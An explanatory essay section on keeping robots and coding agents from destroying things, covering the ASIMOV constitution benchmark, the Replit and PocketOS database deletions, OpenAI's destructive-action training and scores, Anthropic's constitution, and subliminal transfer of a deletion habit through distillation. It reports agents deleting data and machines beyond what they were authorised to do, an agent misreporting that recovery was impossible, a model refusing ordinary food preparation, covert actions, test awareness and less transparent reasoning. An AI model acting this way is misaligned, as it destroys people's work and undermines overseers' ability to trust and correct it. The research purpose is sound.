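The researchers compare this to nightmares, which may let people rehearse threats without facing them. Each picture comes with several situations, which bring in some of the exceptions that a rule against breaking things needs. Cutting through a table leg with the chainsaw may be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing a dining table.

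The process yields far too many rules for one prompt. The researchers got the best results by going through the list and keeping a rule only if it covered something new and didn't conflict with the rules already chosen. They also tried picking some at random and having a model summarise them.

In the last stage, a language model amends the rules. It invents a case in which following a rule would be a mistake, adds an amendment to deal with it, and looks for another case. For example, a robot surgeon that took Asimov's first law's ban on injuring people literally would let a patient die, because surgery begins with a cut. Under the amended law, the robot must minimise harm instead. This process finds exceptions automatically, which neither a hand-written list nor a count of examples does, but the model makes up both the cases and the amendments.

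### How much a constitution helps

To score a constitution on their ASIMOV benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini a situation and an instruction, with a picture for some questions, and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. They then compared Gemini's answers with people's votes on whether the instruction was undesirable. The "alignment rate" is the share of questions on which the model and people agreed, so it measures approval, as Delphi's accuracy does.

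They scored every constitution twice. In the second test, they told the model in the prompt that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still strictly follow its constitution. This resembles the Inverted World, except that the corruption is in an instruction rather than in the lessons.

| Constitution | Ordinary test | Reversed test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
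| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| The same nine, amended ten times | 87.9% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 32 rules from images | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules inspired by science fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

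The paper's headline figure, the 84.3% in the last row, is an average of the two tests, and the lead of the generated rules comes almost entirely from the reversed one. In the ordinary test, the best set of generated rules in the table did no better than Anthropic's nine principles after amendment, and only about four points better than no constitution. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Until the researchers amended them, the 32 rules from images made the model perform slightly worse than it did with no constitution.

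The comparison favours the generated constitutions in two other ways. Without a constitution, the model had no rules to check the instruction against, so it had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this puts it at a disadvantage. The winning constitution was also the best of 339 that they compared on the same questions, so part of its lead may be luck.

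The reversed test shows an advantage of specific prohibitions. After one amendment, a short constitution that appeals to what a good person would do scored 88.8% in the ordinary test, higher than anything in the table, but only 61.3% in the reversed one. What it forbids depends on what the model treats as good, whereas a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" forbids the same thing regardless. "Do not break the vase" has the same advantage over "respect people's things", but it protects only the vase.

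Amending the rules didn't always help. The average score for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten amendments. Amending also made the rules much longer. After ten rounds, the 128 rules from images had grown from about 12,500 characters to about 298,000, or roughly 50,000 words.

This length undermines the main reason for having a constitution. Sermanet and colleagues give three reasons to extract rules from a model that evidently contains them already: smaller models may lack the knowledge, shared rules make different models behave alike, and, most importantly, people can read, change and cite the rules. The third reason is persuasive when the rules fit on a page. An owner can then delete a generated rule such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision", or keep it if the robot works in a hospital. She is unlikely to find that rule in amendments as long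 as a novel. The unamended 128 rules inspired by science fiction, at about 17,400 characters, seem a better compromise at 81.7%.

### The banana and the egg

A person can read a rule and still not know how a model will apply it. Sermanet and colleagues connected Gemini to a video call, gave it a generated constitution, and had people show it objects on a table. Gemini found no violation when told to use a knife on a banana. When it was told to use the knife on a hand, it cited entry 29, "I should avoid harming living things", and proposed removing the hand from the board.

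The model also once refused to let anyone cut a banana, because it classed the banana as a fragile item, which entry 35 of its constitution protected. It objected to cutting an egg too, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers count the banana as an error and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. To a cook, both are the same mistake, because the model treated ordinary food preparation as damage. The mistake is easy to find and correct because the constitution was explicit and the model could name the entry it was applying.

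A constitution can also catch orders that someone has tampered with. Earlier researchers had tricked language models that control robots into issuing dangerous commands. Sermanet and colleagues gave seven such commands for a self-driving car, including driving into a bus, a barrier or a pedestrian, to a second copy of the model to check. With one generated constitution, the checker caught all seven. Without a constitution it caught five, or all seven if the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step and a reminder that the situation was real. With so few cases, the results mainly support using a separate checker, with or without a constitution.

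They left out the commands that came without pictures. They point out that if someone tells a robot to deliver a cake and the package is really a bomb, no constitution can help, because the robot has no reliable information that contradicts the lie. The same applies to most lies about ownership, so a checker with the rule "respect the property of others" would accept Jake's claim as readily as Baxter did.

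### Injury and property

For testing, Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 injury cases from 2023, which about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments had reported to a national surveillance system. A typical entry describes a 56-year-old woman who cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. Gemini turned such cases into questions about what would make an injury more or less likely. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. In another, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and may or may not put up warning signs.

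The paper also describes hospital reports as a possible source of rules, but the only rules from real-world data that it tested came from the images. The injury questions are therefore a fair test of whether the rules work beyond the images used to generate them. Without a constitution, Gemini agreed with people on 89.7% of these questions. Asimov's laws lowered this to 87.6%, and six rules generated from images raised it to 94.7%. With the same six rules, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, went from 90.6% to 93.2%. The results are encouraging, but people had labelled only 163 of the injury instructions, so Gemini's gain of five points amounts to about eight of them.

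These results provide little evidence about how well robots avoid damaging property. Of the 2.9 million instructions in the whole collection, 79% come from hospital injury reports, which mention broken objects only when someone was hurt. The pictures and dilemmas could cover property damage, but Sermanet and colleagues report scores by the source of the questions, not by what would be harmed, so the 84.3% score doesn't show how well the model protects belongings.

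The rules also emphasize people's safety more than property. The paper prints 18 entries from one generated constitution, and only one mentions property: "I should respect the privacy and property of others". The first, second and fifteenth entries all concern people's safety or well-being. A longer constitution also includes rules against dropping objects from a height and touching obstacles in the robot's path. Both rules would protect a vase whether or not its owner is known.

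Better records might correct the imbalance. Insurers keep claims for accidental damage, which describe what broke, how it happened and what it cost, and a model could turn them into questions as Gemini did with the injury reports. That would help with instructions that are bad in themselves, such as an order to put a soft toy on a hot stove, but not with an order to put a wineglass away, which no sensible constitution forbids. In Balaji and colleagues' tests, the robot damaged things while carrying out harmless instructions of this kind because of how it moved its arm, which happens after a checker that reads the instruction has approved it.

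## Coding agents told, and then trained, not to destroy data

Coding agents can also do damage while carrying out harmless instructions. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on somebody's computer, so it has many chances to delete the wrong thing while fixing a bug. Its worst mistakes are destructive actions, which irreversibly delete or overwrite data or accounts. Companies already use these agents where they can reach data that customers depend on, and at two companies an agent deleted the live database despite written rules. AI developers have also tried to train models not to take such actions. OpenAI rewards its models for leaving people's edits alone, and Anthropic trains its models on a written explanation of the values it wants them to have.

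### The code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It still deleted his live production database.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback to an earlier saved state would not work, according to Fortune (2025). It claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Fortune says he recovered the data manually, which is consistent with his post if he started the rollback himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this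 unacceptable. NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and an investigation.

The agent probably understood the order, since it could state the rule it had broken. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent as writing, "I understand you're not okay with me making database changes without permission." Robots that failed on negated instructions, by contrast, seemed to miss the meaning of "except". The agent may have lost the order, because a language model works from a limited amount of text and early messages can drop out of a long conversation. Or the order may still have been in that text but had too little influence on the next command.

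Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking". That would mean the agent overrode the order, which seems the most likely reading. But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the conversation, and has no reliable record of what caused the deletion. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of why the rule failed, though it is decent evidence that the rule was somewhere in the conversation.

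To prevent a repeat, Masad said, Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, and was working on a "planning-only" mode in which users could talk to the agent without risk to their code. The freeze had apparently been only an instruction in a chat, and the agent could still change the live database. Once the databases are separate, an agent working on the development copy can't reach customers' data, even if it misreads or ignores its instructions. This is a hard constraint, like the one that excluded every route through the vase, except that the agent doesn't have to apply it.

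### Nine seconds

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted his company's production database and the backups stored with it. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the data in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

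According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found that two sets of credentials didn't match and fixed the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It used an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it had come across while working. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed the agent to delete a volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the written safety rules it had violated.

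Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS at first had to rebuild what it could by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, but The Verge says the data was eventually recovered.

This failure looks different from Replit's. TechSpot describes a mistake that should have stayed within staging, the environment where developers try out changes before customers see them. If the agent mistook the volume for part of staging, it may have had an adequate rule but misidentified what it was deleting. A rule against destroying customers' data doesn't protect data mistaken for a test copy. The agent would also need a rule to check what a volume contains before deleting it. The Verge cautions that the details may be unreliable because some of them come from the agent itself.

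Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. Railway's interface let one command erase a volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the tokens gave access to far more than one job needed. Any one of these would have been easier to fix than the model's judgement. But there was a precedent for the agent using a token it had found. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report Anthropic published with the model, had described the model finding another person's access token during a coding task and using it without permission.

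### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats data deletion as a risk that training should reduce. It points out that an innocent request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead a coding agent to run a dangerous command. For example, `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and `git reset --hard` returns the files to the last version saved in the project's history and discards any changes made since.

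OpenAI had noticed that its Codex programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in twenty files, and halfway through the user corrects a price in one of them. The agent's next test fails because the file has changed. The agent resets the files, which restores the wrong price, then repeats its own edits and passes the test. If the reward depends only on the test, with no term for the user's work, this run scores as well as one that keeps the correction. The box-carrying robot's reward function likewise had no term for the vase.

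To supply the missing term, OpenAI added a second model to the reinforcement learning. This "user model" simulates a user who makes conflicting edits while the agent works, and the agent receives a reward if it finishes the run without reverting them. The method has an advantage over lessons from real people because the training program can identify exactly which edits the simulated user made, whereas Baxter had to guess about ownership. The agent still has to infer which edits are the user's from the state of the files.

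In the Codex command-line program, OpenAI also instructed the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing, so the model people used there had been both trained and told not to destroy data.

OpenAI built a test of whether all this worked. The table gives the avoidance scores of successive models, which run from 0 to 1, and two scores from a harder test that the company introduced with GPT-5.4.

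| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes only its own work | Keeps the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

The step from 0.76 to 0.88 is the largest in the first column. It fits OpenAI's account of the training but doesn't prove it, since successive products differ in many other ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement and pointed to the remaining 12%. If the score is the chance of getting through one conflict safely, and conflicts are independent, an agent that scores 0.88 gets through five safely only 53% of the time. Ordinary work should go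 better, because the test creates conflicts on purpose.

The score also covers a narrow kind of damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the test as measuring whether a model can complete tasks without overwriting changes and data that testers have inserted into its working environment. The agents at Replit and PocketOS deleted whole databases, and a model could preserve the testers' changes well enough to score highly but still delete a database.

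### The same rule in a slightly different task

The harder test shows that the learned rule was narrow. An agent works for a long time in a folder that other people are also changing, then has to undo its own changes and leave everyone else's in place. The rule OpenAI wanted also covers this case. But if the scores are shares of cases, GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the easier test, kept the user's work in only 8% of cases here, fewer than its predecessor.

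The model may have learned to avoid reverting changes while pursuing other goals, but not when reverting was itself the task. It may also have lost track, over a long run, of which changes were its own. The first problem calls for a better rule about whose edits to remove, and the second for better records of who made them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the company trained the next model on this situation, with simulated user work to protect, and that the share of cases in which the user's work survived rose to 53%.

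OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 kept the user's work intact in 57% of cases, only slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but that perfect reversions rose from 18% to 52%. If a perfect reversion requires leaving the user's work intact, then GPT-5.4 completed the reversion in about a third of the cases where it had preserved that work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine tenths. The improvement was therefore mostly in completing reversions. GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in more than four cases out of ten, though these cases were deliberately difficult.

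### How much of the score was an instruction

According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI ran its models in previous evaluations with extra cautionary text in the prompt to help them avoid overwriting things. The earlier scores of up to 0.90 therefore measured the combined effect of training and an explicit instruction, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without the additional warnings, partly so that they would work more independently. The flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. The same table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.88, slightly lower than the 0.90 in its own card, and OpenAI warns that such comparison figures come from recent versions and can shift. The drop of 0.05 from GPT-5.5 to Sol is small, which suggests that Sol learned most of the prohibition in training. But the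 two models differ in other respects, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of removing the warnings.

The card also reports for the first time how often a model both avoided overwriting anything and did the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol each scored 0.44. If these are shares of the same runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, and in another 39% it overwrote nothing but got the task wrong. This combined measure corresponds to safe completion in the robot experiments, and it is useful because an agent that never touched a file would get a perfect score for avoidance alone.

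### The wrong virtual machines

OpenAI also monitors what its models do inside the company, and the GPT-5.6 card includes summaries of what it found. In one case a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed the working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

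This case is better evidence than either public incident of how an agent treated the order it was given, because the developer's monitor recorded what the user had authorised. Sol had a permission with clear limits. When the permission didn't fit what Sol found, Sol applied it to something similar.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model being too eager to finish and reading instructions too permissively, so that it assumes an action is allowed unless somebody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Gaus and Nichols called this default natural liberty. It suits an agent with delete rights badly, because no user would think to forbid the deletion of machines 5, 6 and 7.

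Pressure to finish the task makes the problem worse. OpenAI says that Sol took severely unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, a category that includes deleting data from cloud storage without approval. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the reason, and the effect was stronger when the prompt told the model to keep going. The absolute rates were low, but the model, which scored 0.83 on a test of preserving other people's edits, still sometimes destroyed other people's work when preserving it would have meant stopping to ask.

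OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office environments. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour. In a correction added six days after publication, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and listed the models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

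Checking what such a model has learned may also be getting harder. Sol openly described its planned deletions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, which helped a second model spot destructive behaviour from that reasoning alone. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, according to its card. An agent that rarely deletes the wrong thing and seldom mentions it in advance could be safer overall but harder to supervise.

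### Reasons instead of orders

Anthropic's third method is to explain the values behind the rules. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is a long document addressed mainly to the model. Anthropic uses it throughout training. For example, Claude models use it to rank possible answers and to write training examples, some of which are meant to teach the model what the document says. If the training works, the model acts on the values without needing the document in its prompt. Sermanet and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models a constitution in the prompt.

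According to the constitution, rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules don't anticipate every situation, and an agent that follows them rigidly can do harm where they no longer serve their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new cases but is less predictable, and Anthropic prefers it in most matters.

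Anthropic also argues that a model trained on a narrow rule may draw a broad conclusion about itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional subject comes up, even when this doesn't help the person. A model trained to follow this rule might infer that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and this could affect everything else it does. Similarly, an agent trained to ask before deleting any file, including temporary files it made a minute earlier, might learn that the purpose of asking is to avoid blame. It would then have no reason to look closely at whether a deletion would destroy something important.

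The document is more specific about irreversible actions. It lets Claude avoid needless interruptions during long tasks, for instance by making its choices clear and easy to undo. But it asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Under this rule, an action isn't allowed just because nobody has prohibited it, which is closer to what an owner wants. Sol's user had not prohibited the deletion of machine 6, but would surely have done so if asked.

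PocketOS is an awkward case for this approach. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within weeks of publishing the constitution and presumably trained it on that text or an earlier version. The agent then did almost exactly what the text warns against when it deleted a volume without being asked to and without pausing to confirm. One deletion isn't enough to estimate how often such things happen, and Cursor's own instructions also shaped the agent's behaviour. But it shows that a model can fail to pause even when its training explains why it should and its instructions include written safety rules.

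### Which deletions deserve a fixed rule

Anthropic's constitution contains a short list of hard constraints that Claude should never violate, whatever the instructions or arguments. They cover extreme cases such as help with weapons of mass destruction and attacks on power grids or water systems. The list doesn't include deleting a customer's database, so Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement to prevent that.

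These constraints only forbid actions, so Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by declining to act, as the document notes. They therefore never conflict with one another, unlike the norms of Scheutz's robots. An agent could usually obey a ban on destroying data the same way. But if it is halfway through moving a database, stopping could leave the data unusable, much as the robot arm spilled water by halting too fast.

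There is a good case for a fixed rule about production data by the constitution's own standards. The constitution says that rules make most sense where mistakes are severe enough for predictability to be critical, where judgement may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Losing a company's records is that severe, and the incidents suggest that agents' judgement may not be robust. Firms do retire old databases, but such exceptions are rare, and asking the owner first is a minor inconvenience compared with losing the data.

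Mowshowitz proposes something similar on a smaller scale. He argues that a few commands cause most of the serious trouble, so developers could add safeguards to those commands. The model wouldn't have to ask the user every time, but could stop and consider whether the command is necessary and what it might destroy. He answers the objection that an agent could get the same effect in other ways by saying that it would have to intend to evade the safeguards. That answer seems too quick, because a list of dangerous commands, like a list of vases, misses whatever isn't on it. The PocketOS agent deleted the database through Railway's interface, using none of the commands that OpenAI's card names, and nothing suggests that it was trying to evade anything.

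A rule that covered every deletion would avoid this problem, but coding agents delete files all the time, and a user who has to approve fifty harmless deletions will probably approve the fifty-first without reading it. OpenAI now also tests whether agents ask for confirmation to avoid tasks they could simply do. It combines training with instruction by training its models to follow a written policy on when to ask, which developers can adapt to their own products. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 for general confirmations and 0.98 for financial transactions.

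The most dependable fixed rules are enforced outside the model. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and stops the agent from changing files outside its working folder. An agent under those limits couldn't have sent Railway a command. But users can lift the limits, and often have to, because much useful work needs the network. A learned prohibition is hardest to replace inside the working folder, where the sandbox can't protect a user's edits because the agent must be able to change those files to do its job.

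### Whether an explanation carries over

Anthropic's argument depends on the empirical claim that a model which has learned reasons will behave well in situations its training didn't cover. Two published experiments are relevant to this claim, although neither involved deleting data.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models at Anthropic with feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and, for example, expressed no interest in gaining power, which the principle doesn't mention. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. These results partly support Anthropic's preference for general values, but they also support adding a specific rule about whatever one most wants to protect. The evidence came from what the models wrote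 in conversation, so it doesn't show whether they would avoid deleting data.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested actions as well, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models a short written specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user, and trained the models to reason about it before acting. In 26 evaluations unlike the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex did far worse when its task changed only slightly, but the models, the behaviour and the tests all differ, so this comparison can't show that explanations generalise better than rewards.

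Some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. The trained models more often wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and when the researchers altered the reasoning to remove this suspicion, covert actions became more common. Tests of destructive actions by coding agents have the same problem, because they have to use data that nobody minds losing, and a capable model may be able to tell.

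## A deletion habit passed from one model to another

OpenAI's rewards and Anthropic's explanations both begin with something people wrote to discourage destructive actions, but a model can also get its habits from another model. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), usually to give a small, cheap model some of the abilities of a large one. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete things, then threw out every output that showed this habit before training students on the rest. The students still became much more likely to destroy data.

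### Owls and lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the underlying effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (2026), by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model in its instructions that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This happened when both models came from the same base model, the trained network that developers start from, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

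One explanation, which Dang and colleagues also consider, is that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Weights are the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, so two models with similar weights may act alike even in matters the training text never mentions.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how the habit could pass from teacher to student. Its output on number lists is a + b, its tendency to delete is b, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to delete raises b to 1, which also raises its output on number lists from 0 to 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to match that output. Both weights contribute equally to the sum, so training raises them equally and stops when each reaches ½. The student now has half the teacher's tendency to delete, although it was trained only on number lists.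 If a model used separate weights for the two jobs, copying the numbers would leave its tendency to delete unchanged.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same dependence on a shared base model when the teacher was good at counting letters. After training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student from a different base model didn't improve, although it could learn the skill when the researchers taught it directly.

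### A teacher that deletes

Dang and colleagues studied what they call a deletion bias, the probability that an agent picks a destructive action on an ambiguous task where archiving something or asking a person would also work. In one task, the agent is told only that an account has had unusual login activity.

In the main experiment, teacher and student were both Llama models with 8 billion weights.

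1. The researchers trained the teacher on 150 deletion tasks until it usually deleted.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test.
3. A filter removed every plan that contained a word for deletion. On average 145 plans remained, with about 1,600 words in total.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those plans and then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, in 500 trials.

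They repeated this with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training.

The plans used no destructive tools, but the menu of tools shown to the models during training still listed them, so the menu itself might have influenced a student. Two groups of control students saw the same menu. One group learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on tasks in the same format as the deletion tasks but with reversible actions. Any effect of the menu alone should appear in these groups too.

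### How often the students destroyed something

In the single-step test, the agent names one action and the trial ends. In the multi-step test, its commands run in a simulated environment, so it can investigate before it acts.

| Model | Destructive action first, single-step | Destructive action first, multi-step | Multi-step trials that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
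| Control: random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control: reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The single-step test overstates how much of the deletion habit students inherited. The first control student had no deletion habit to inherit, but it still chose a destructive action in 16.4% of trials. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the trained teachers' plans, which were very short and went straight to one action. A student that copies this form commits to an action immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. When students could investigate first without penalty, both controls came within two percentage points of the original model. The deleting teacher's students stayed about 20 points above the controls, and this gap is a better measure of what they inherited.

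The experiment is good evidence that a deletion habit can pass from one model to another, but it is much less clear how strong the effect usually is. In the single-step test, the three students chose destruction in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. Each rate is higher than the original model's by more than chance would explain (p ≤ 0.003), but their standard deviation is 25.6 percentage points. With only three students, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0 to 99%.

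Larger models also showed the effect. The single-step rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% for models with 14 billion weights and from 6.6% to 22.8% for models with 32 billion.

The results are harder to interpret when teacher and student were different models. With a Llama teacher, the rate at which Qwen students chose destruction rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This seems to contradict the condition that the two must share a base model, but the form of the plans could explain the 9-point rise, since the random-task control had raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points although its teacher had no deletion habit. One of the three Qwen students chose destruction less often than the original Qwen model. The evidence is somewhat better for a 3-billion-weight Llama, a smaller relative of the teacher. In the multi-step test, 40.9% of its trials ended in destruction, compared with 25.0% before training.

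### Looking for the carrier

The simplest explanation would be that a destructive plan slipped through the filter, so Dang and colleagues had another language model audit the filtered plans. It found one that the word filter had missed. Removing that plan didn't help. Students then chose destruction in 41.8% of trials on average, and the student whose training data had included the plan went from 8.8% to 27.8%. Such a large change from removing a single plan also shows how unstable these results are.

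The terse style of the plans doesn't explain the habit either, because the control teachers wrote in the same style and their students barely changed in the multi-step test. Copying the deleting teacher's visible choices should have made its student more cautious, because the actions in that teacher's remaining plans were milder than those in the reversible-action control's plans.

The filter may itself have passed on information through the plans it removed. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans in the three runs, but at most 3 of 400 from either control. In one run, only 22 of the 60 tasks had any plans left. The missing tasks were presumably the ones the teacher had most often tried to solve by deleting, and someone who read every remaining plan would not notice that those tasks were missing. In 8 of 10 sets of runs, students tended to delete more when the filter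 had removed more. That could be chance, or it could be because a teacher with a stronger habit loses more plans to the filter and also has more of the habit to pass on. For the 14- and 32-billion-weight models, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed on, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for the habit to spread.

Dang and colleagues could not identify the carrier and suggest there may be none. In the two-weight example, too, no particular number on the list carries the habit.

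### Rival explanations

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism in simpler traits, such as a favourite animal. According to one account, a language model has too little internal room to keep all its words separate, so anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely, and training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the effect can occur without this bottleneck. According to another account, the student learns a single steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards the trait. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the best such vector for counting letters. With it, the original model scored 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best student, so a single vector seems to explain only part of what a student can learn.

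The main sceptical result is that of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is a table of the original weights, B and A are two narrow tables that training fills in, and α scales the correction. The width of the narrow tables, called the rank r, limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that animal preferences passed from one model to another best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training could change every weight.

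The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on data from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

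These results count somewhat against the deletion study, since its students were Llama models trained with LoRA at rank 16. The habit might disappear with a different prompt or a more thorough kind of training. But many commercial services for customising models use LoRA, so an effect confined to LoRA would still matter in practice.

The failure in Llama 3.1 is a weaker objection. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models from the same family to give harmful answers in one narrow field, such as medical advice. They then trained student models on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, after filtering out the harmful ones. The students gave harmful answers to 57.6% of test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the training data were solutions to maths problems, the figure was only 25.6%.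 A habit apparently passes on more easily when the training data resemble the test, which may help explain why Llama students picked up deletion from plans for using tools but no favourite animal from lists of numbers. But Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't answer the main objection.

In the closest replication involving an agent's actions, Dubiński and colleagues got a teacher model to hack a chess program to win and had it continue lists of numbers. Students that learned from these lists tried to hack the game in 58.3% of trials, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the controls. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens as well as from its finished lists, so they had more information than the students of the deleting teacher.

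No published experiment in this group used a robot. The closest is *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which models passed preferences for animals and faces to student models through an unrelated task with pictures and numbers. The student models had 2 to 7 billion weights and were of the same general type as the first part of π0.5, the model that controlled the arm with the steel bowl. However, a preference for an animal is very different from a habit of gripping objects carelessly.

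### Inspecting the lessons

The father's four scoldings fitted several rules, all of them about breaking things, whereas the plans that remained after filtering weren't about deletion at all. Reading such plans may therefore reveal nothing useful about what they teach. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* adds that even an investigator who correctly traced a behaviour to its training data might not see how the two are related.

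Paraphrasing the training texts doesn't stop the transfer either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted the preference.

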